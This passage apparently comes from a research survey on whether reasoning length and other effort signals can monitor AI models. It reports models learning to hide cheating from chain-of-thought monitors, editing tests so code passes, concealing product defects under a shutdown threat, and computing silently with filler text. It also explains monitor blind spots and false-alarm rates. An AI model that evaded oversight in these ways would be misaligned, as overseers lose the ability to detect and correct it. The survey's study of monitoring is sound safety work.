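A provider could therefore treat unusually short reasoning as a warning that its text monitor has little to examine, whether or not length reveals any hidden state. OpenAI found that asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, made monitoring more effective, especially at low effort. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning rather than the model's reply. A provider could also replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort, which can be much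 easier to monitor at similar ability. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax".

### Training against a monitor

The best-known warning about using a monitor in training is a March 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a penalty for reasoning openly about cheating led a model to hide it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report the experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They counted the model as cheating if its code passed the tests only because it had edited them, against instructions in the prompt. Without the penalty, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught almost all such cheating halfway through training, but with the penalty that share fell to near zero.

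The penalty helped early in training, when the penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated no more. But a developer with no independent way to detect cheating wouldn't know when to stop. Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it only to discard flagged answers, with up to 32 attempts per task. This kept cheating low, but often none of the model's answers passed the monitor.

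Later work shows that a model can learn concealment even when training does not penalize its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe. The model may carry this habit over from its answers to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training rewards both.

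In another experiment, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. Partway through training the length levelled off, but monitorability kept falling. Some chains of thought consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". A provider tracking average length would have noticed the shortening but not the later decline in monitorability.

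Some of this damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hide product defects from customers and to make its reasoning about this less legible. It had learned this from documents about a monitor and a threat of shutdown. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6% of runs, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Further training made the model disclose more defects and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught.

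#### Would a penalty on effort do the same?

Suppose a developer decided to train against an effort signal, using

reward = task score − penalty × effort signal

Training strengthens whatever raises this total, which could be cheating less or cheating in a way that the signal doesn't detect. Wang and colleagues predict that penalising high scores on TRACE, their method of forcing early answers, would produce cheating with low scores, but they left the experiment to future work.

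The closest available test uses a simpler measure, the share of reasoning spent on a question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3-235B two mathematics questions at once. They rewarded it for answering the second correctly and subtracted that question's share of the total reasoning from the reward. They wanted to see whether the model would hide work on the second question inside its reasoning about the first. With a monitor in place to discourage this, the model instead wrote at great length about the first question. If the second question takes 300 tokens, its share is 50% when the first also takes 300 but 10% when the first takes 2,700, so the penalty shrinks even though the model does just as much work on the second question.

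A monitor can also influence training without being part of the reward. Baker and colleagues point out that if developers repair only the loopholes their monitor finds, training may favour the ones it misses. They had seen no evidence of this. The same risk would apply to a monitor based on deliberation effort.

### Can a model shape its reasoning on request?

To avoid a monitor, a model would need some control over its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests this ability in 13 reasoning models, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model wrote in its reasoning that it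 was failing to comply, then continued to fail.

Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced it, and in one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

None of the instructions OpenAI describes asks for a particular amount of reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model can control the length of its reasoning. Controlling length may be much easier, because a model can write less just by stopping sooner, whereas to avoid a keyword it has to comply at every token. If it had a 99.9% chance of complying at each token, it would avoid the keyword for 300 tokens 74% of the time, but for 3,000 tokens only 5% of the time.

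Other evidence on control of length is mixed. L1 training made length depend on a number in the prompt, and in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, merely mentioning a monitor could shorten the model's reasoning. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues told models to stop as soon as they noticed missing information, the models kept going. Current models may therefore have rough control over length that improves quickly with training. A fair test would be to ask the same models to match the length of an ordinary answer while working on something that normally takes longer, then compare the results with their scores for control of content.

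### Computation with nothing to read

A token count also misses any deliberation that the tokens don't express. Baherwani and colleagues tested for this by having 13 leading models answer arithmetic problems without a chain of thought. In one condition, filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, came between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. Each prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

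The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

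Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on multi-step arithmetic, but its API doesn't let researchers insert text into the model's reply, which may have distorted the result.

In a second experiment, the system prompt's instructions were to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the answer was odd. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 followed this rule on 44.5% of the odd answers, up from 33.5% without it, and its multiplication was no worse. It made no significant gains on two harder rules. The extra task was small, since a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which the model can check from their last digits. Still, a reader could not have told from the output whether the model had made the check.

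Because the filler was fixed, every response with filler had about the same length, whether or not the filler helped. A monitor that counts tokens therefore could not measure how much useful work the model had done. Even with no filler, Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the multi-step problems without writing any reasoning.

This result is easy to overstate. The gains are small compared with those from an ordinary chain of thought, and the researchers supplied the filler, so the models did not choose to reason this way. The filler may not have given the models extra room for calculation. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the model couldn't use the question while processing the filler, which suggests some other effect, such as a change in where the model directs its attention. Attempts to train the same model to benefit more from filler mostly failed.

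### Why hard problems still take tokens

The main argument for expecting effort to remain visible is that a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has to use written text for any calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass. Information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and the only way to return a result from the top layer to the bottom is to write a token.

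Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Operations that can happen side by side don't add to it. Adding up four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, they calculated an upper limit of

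11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the context)

or 11,662 at the maximum context length. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps, so a long prompt does little to help a model reason silently.

The limit implies a minimum amount of writing. If a calculation needed a million such operations in sequence, this model would need at least 86 passes, and so would have to write at least 85 tokens before the final pass. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so their reasoning could become much shorter before reaching that minimum. The true minimum is probably higher, because 11,662 is an upper limit on depth and no model is likely to use every step productively.

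*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly sequential task into a few tokens. But it also notes that a single pass may be enough for tasks such as classification. This seriously limits the signals discussed here, because recognising that a prompt looks like a test, or that a request is dangerous, is closer to classification than to a long calculation. The probes that predicted refusals from the first token of reasoning suggest that models can do much of this work before they write anything. The argument therefore implies that training cannot remove the tokens a model needs to solve a hard problem, but it does not rule out training away the extra tokens that might reveal what the model suspects.

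In one group of OpenAI's test tasks, for example, the tools were broken or essential information was missing, and the model misbehaved if it claimed to have finished anyway. Guan and colleagues found some lies that left no evidence in the model's reasoning. They attribute this to the simplicity of the lie, which required no planning.

New designs could weaken even the protection for hard problems. For a network with *L* layers, *T* tokens and activations of size *D*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that opaque serial depth grows roughly as follows:

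| Design | Growth in depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens barely changes the first expression but makes the second nearly ten times larger. The second grows because a recurrent layer can pass unreadable results from each token to the next.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that opaque serial depth in open-weight models has risen only gradually in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as stating that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed unreadable internal states back into the network could increase depth far more.

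Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary later training, including length penalties, from their version of the measure, so a model could keep the same depth while its reasoning became shorter or harder to read. The advantage of this version is that developers can calculate it before training a model, and Sheffield and colleagues want them to publish it.

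## How many false alarms would such a monitor raise?

Even if the signal still worked after further training, it would have to pick out a few bad runs among many ordinary ones. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million runs. A detector that catches 80% of the bad runs at a 1% false-positive rate raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 126 is real. A false-positive rate of 0.1% still produces about 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 ordinary runs.

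In general,

share of alarms that are real = *b* × *t* ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When bad runs are rare, lowering *f* matters far more than raising *t*. Catching all 100 bad runs instead of 80 would add only 20 true alarms, while a tenfold cut in *f* removes about 9,000 false ones.

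A monitor that used only reasoning length would fall far short of an 80% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. If log lengths are normally distributed, reaching 80% would require the means to be about 3.2 standard deviations apart, or an AUROC of 0.99. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about twice as much when told to lie, which is one of the largest effects in this field. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in log length, the monitor would catch only 17% of such lies at a 1% false-positive rate. If suspicion of a test lengthened reasoning by 10%, the monitor would catch 1.6% of the suspicious runs, compared with 1% if it flagged runs at random.

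### Correcting for the task

A monitor can do better if it predicts how long the reasoning should be and scores only the difference:

excess = (ln(actual length) − ln(expected length)) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in ordinary runs. Suppose *s* is 0.5, a proof expected to take 4,000 tokens takes 5,000, and a table-reformatting request expected to take 300 takes 1,100. The proof scores 0.4 and the table scores 2.6. A threshold on raw length would flag the proof first, but a score threshold of 2.33, which about 1% of ordinary runs exceed, flags only the table. If the proof had taken 1,000 tokens, it would score −2.8, and a monitor for copied answers could flag it as too short.

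The next table shows the benefit of better prediction. It assumes a million runs, 100 of them bad, and a hidden state that doubles reasoning length. The false-positive rate is fixed at 1%, so each row has about 10,000 false alarms.

| Quality of the prediction | *s* | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a mixed stream of requests | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fairly good | 0.5 | 17 |
| Limited mainly by run-to-run variation | 0.3 | 49 |

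Published predictors fall between the last two rows at best. Wang and colleagues tested their bill-auditing predictors on the output of open-weight models, so they knew the true lengths. These are the results for one 1.5-billion-parameter predictor:

| | General | Mathematics | Coding | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 33% of the true length | 88% | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| Average error on one answer | 18% | 36% | 48% | 34% |
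| Error in the total for the whole dataset | 5% | 7% | 8% | 17% |

The result for general questions is partly due to their taking similar numbers of tokens. The middle three fifths took between 500 and 1,100 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 in mathematics. A simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer came within 33% of the token count on 68% of the general questions, but on only 27% of the mathematics problems. An average error of 36% corresponds to an *s* of roughly 0.4, at which the monitor would catch about 28 of the 100 bad runs in the example above.

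A monitor could also predict the length of a response from the prompt alone. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports an average error of 26.9% on mathematics prompts, for which the researchers sampled 64 responses each. Updating the prediction as the response unfolded reduced the error to 15.1%. Such updates are useful for scheduling work on a server, but they could defeat the purpose of a monitor, because the expected length would rise as the suspicious reasoning went on.

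A baseline can also remove the signal if it predicts the extra reasoning caused by suspicion of a test. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) argues that reasoning length is predictable because models adjust it to the difficulty of the question, and *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicted it with a probe on the model's activations while the model processed the question. But those activations may also reflect suspicion. If suspicion lengthens reasoning, the probe's estimate will be higher on prompts that raise suspicion, and subtracting it will cancel the effect. Subtracting the estimate of a separate model trained on past runs can also cancel the effect if the monitored model has always written more on prompts that look like tests.

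Some of the remaining variation comes from the random choice of the first reasoning token. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that changing this token substantially changes how much the model goes on to write, even when the next stretch of text stays the same. A provider could include the token in its prediction, but customers can't see it.

Output length is even harder to predict for agents. *OUTLETS* (2026), another study of length prediction, found reasoning models harder to predict because their outputs are longer and more variable. For its reasoning model, it kept only the first turn of each conversation, since the model may compress or drop earlier reasoning in later turns. This excludes the later turns, where agents do most of their work.

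### Two signals instead of one

Suppose a monitor has two detectors, each of which catches 80% of bad runs at a 1% false-positive rate, and raises an alarm only when both flag a run. The benefit of requiring both depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

| | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80 | 10,000 |
| Two independent detectors | 64 | 100 |
| Two detectors misled by the same hard requests | 64 | 2,000 |
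| Two detectors that always agree | 80 | 10,000 |

In the third row, all the false alarms come from the hardest 5% of requests, where each detector wrongly flags one run in five. Each detector still has an overall false-positive rate of 1%, but both flag the same innocent run 20 times as often as independent detectors would. If the monitor instead raised an alarm when either of two independent detectors flagged a run, it would catch 96 bad runs and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

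Reasoning length and token entropy could easily behave like the detectors in the third row, because a difficult problem can raise both. Response time adds almost no information to a token count. Tool calls might be more independent, since an agent can look up the machine's name without reasoning at length about it. However, none of the studies described so far measured how often effort signals fail together.

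Combining weak signals helps less. If two signals each separate good runs from bad by one standard deviation, each has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging them raises the AUROC to 0.84 if they are independent, but only to 0.77 if their correlation is 0.8.

### Judging a model over many runs

A monitor can also add up evidence over many runs of one model. If a hidden state shifts every run by *d* standard deviations, the average of *n* independent runs shifts by *d*√*n* of its own standard deviations. To catch 80% of affected models at a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor needs

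*n* = (3.17 ÷ *d*)²

When *s* is 0.5, the monitor would need about 280 runs to detect a model that deliberately failed every question in a test and wrote 10% more because of it. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to only about 430 runs.

Pooling works only if the state is present in most of the runs. If it affects one run in ten, the average shift is a tenth as large and the monitor needs about 28,000 runs. Pooling could therefore help reveal a steady tendency to underperform, but it could not reveal a single act of sabotage in ten thousand tasks.

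Errors in the baseline also don't average out completely. In the results above, the medical predictor's total for the whole dataset was off by 17%. With an error that large, the monitor could miss a 10% shift however many runs it collected. Comparing two versions of a model on identical prompts would avoid this problem, but ordinary training also changes reasoning length, as it did in Olmo 3.

### Which uses could tolerate these errors?

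A false alarm does the least harm when it only sends the run to a more careful reader, such as a language model that examines the whole trajectory. To catch 80% of runs whose reasoning had doubled in length, a monitor with an *s* of 0.5 would have to forward 29% of the innocent runs. With an *s* of 0.3, it would forward 7%. This would greatly reduce the amount of reading, but the monitor would still miss one bad run in five.

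The first stage of Anthropic's search for cases of unauthorised access passed only 1.9% of the transcripts to the second stage, though it looked for signs of internet access, not for effort. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access, so improving the second stage could not have helped.

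A more promising use is auditing training environments, the tasks on which reinforcement learning trains a model. Each environment produces many runs, so a monitor can pool the evidence, and loopholes may be fairly common. Suppose 10 of 200 environments have one. A detector that catches 80% of them at a 5% false-positive rate would flag 8 of the flawed environments and 9 or 10 sound ones, few enough for an engineer to review. TRACE, which forces early answers, suits this job better than raw length, which did not separate cheating models from honest ones. In August 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

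Developers also want to know whether a model took a test at face value. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. False alarms are a smaller problem here because the condition isn't rare, and the developer mainly needs to know how common it is. If a detector's error rates are known, then

true share = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

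If *t* is 80% and *f* is 10%, a detector that flags 38% of transcripts implies that the model was aware in 40% of all transcripts. A weak detector makes this correction useless. If suspicion adds 10% to reasoning length and *s* is 0.5, a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate catches only 13.8% of the aware transcripts. A developer who mistook the false-positive rate for 11% would then estimate that the model was aware in 18% of transcripts instead of 40%.

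Blocking an action leaves the least room for error. If an agent takes 200 actions in a task and a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them, 87% of tasks will have at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the figure is 18%. No effort signal studied so far is close to accurate enough to block actions.

### What laboratories run today

The monitors that laboratories describe analyze text. One from OpenAI, based on GPT-5.4, has access to all of an internal coding agent's inputs, actions and chain of thought. In about five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts for human review. That is fewer than one in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. This alarm rate doesn't measure how many bad runs the monitor missed.

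Some runs also never reach a monitor. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports on a review by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the activity of its internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If bad runs were equally common in the unmonitored activity, a detector that catches 80% of the bad runs it checks would catch between 60% and 75% of all bad runs. An agent trying to avoid the monitor would behave worse where it wasn't monitored.

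At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for people to review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. At that pace, people would need almost four years to review the 10,000 false alarms in the opening example. According to the post, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed at the time.

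Token counts would also have to compete with other methods that need little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes only a few extra tokens because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages depend on the stronger classifier's verdicts, so the share of all harmful conversations caught could be lower. The method is also meant to detect misuse by users. A model that was hiding its own misconduct might not report it, so a signal that doesn't depend on the model's honesty could still be useful.

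No laboratory appears to have reported using reasoning length, or any other measure of effort, to monitor for misbehaviour. Practical work on predicting length is aimed at auditing bills and scheduling servers.

METR has also questioned how much Anthropic's existing methods would detect. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was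 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and their conclusions didn't change. If they are right about the monitoring, a short weekly list of alarms is weak evidence that little is going wrong.
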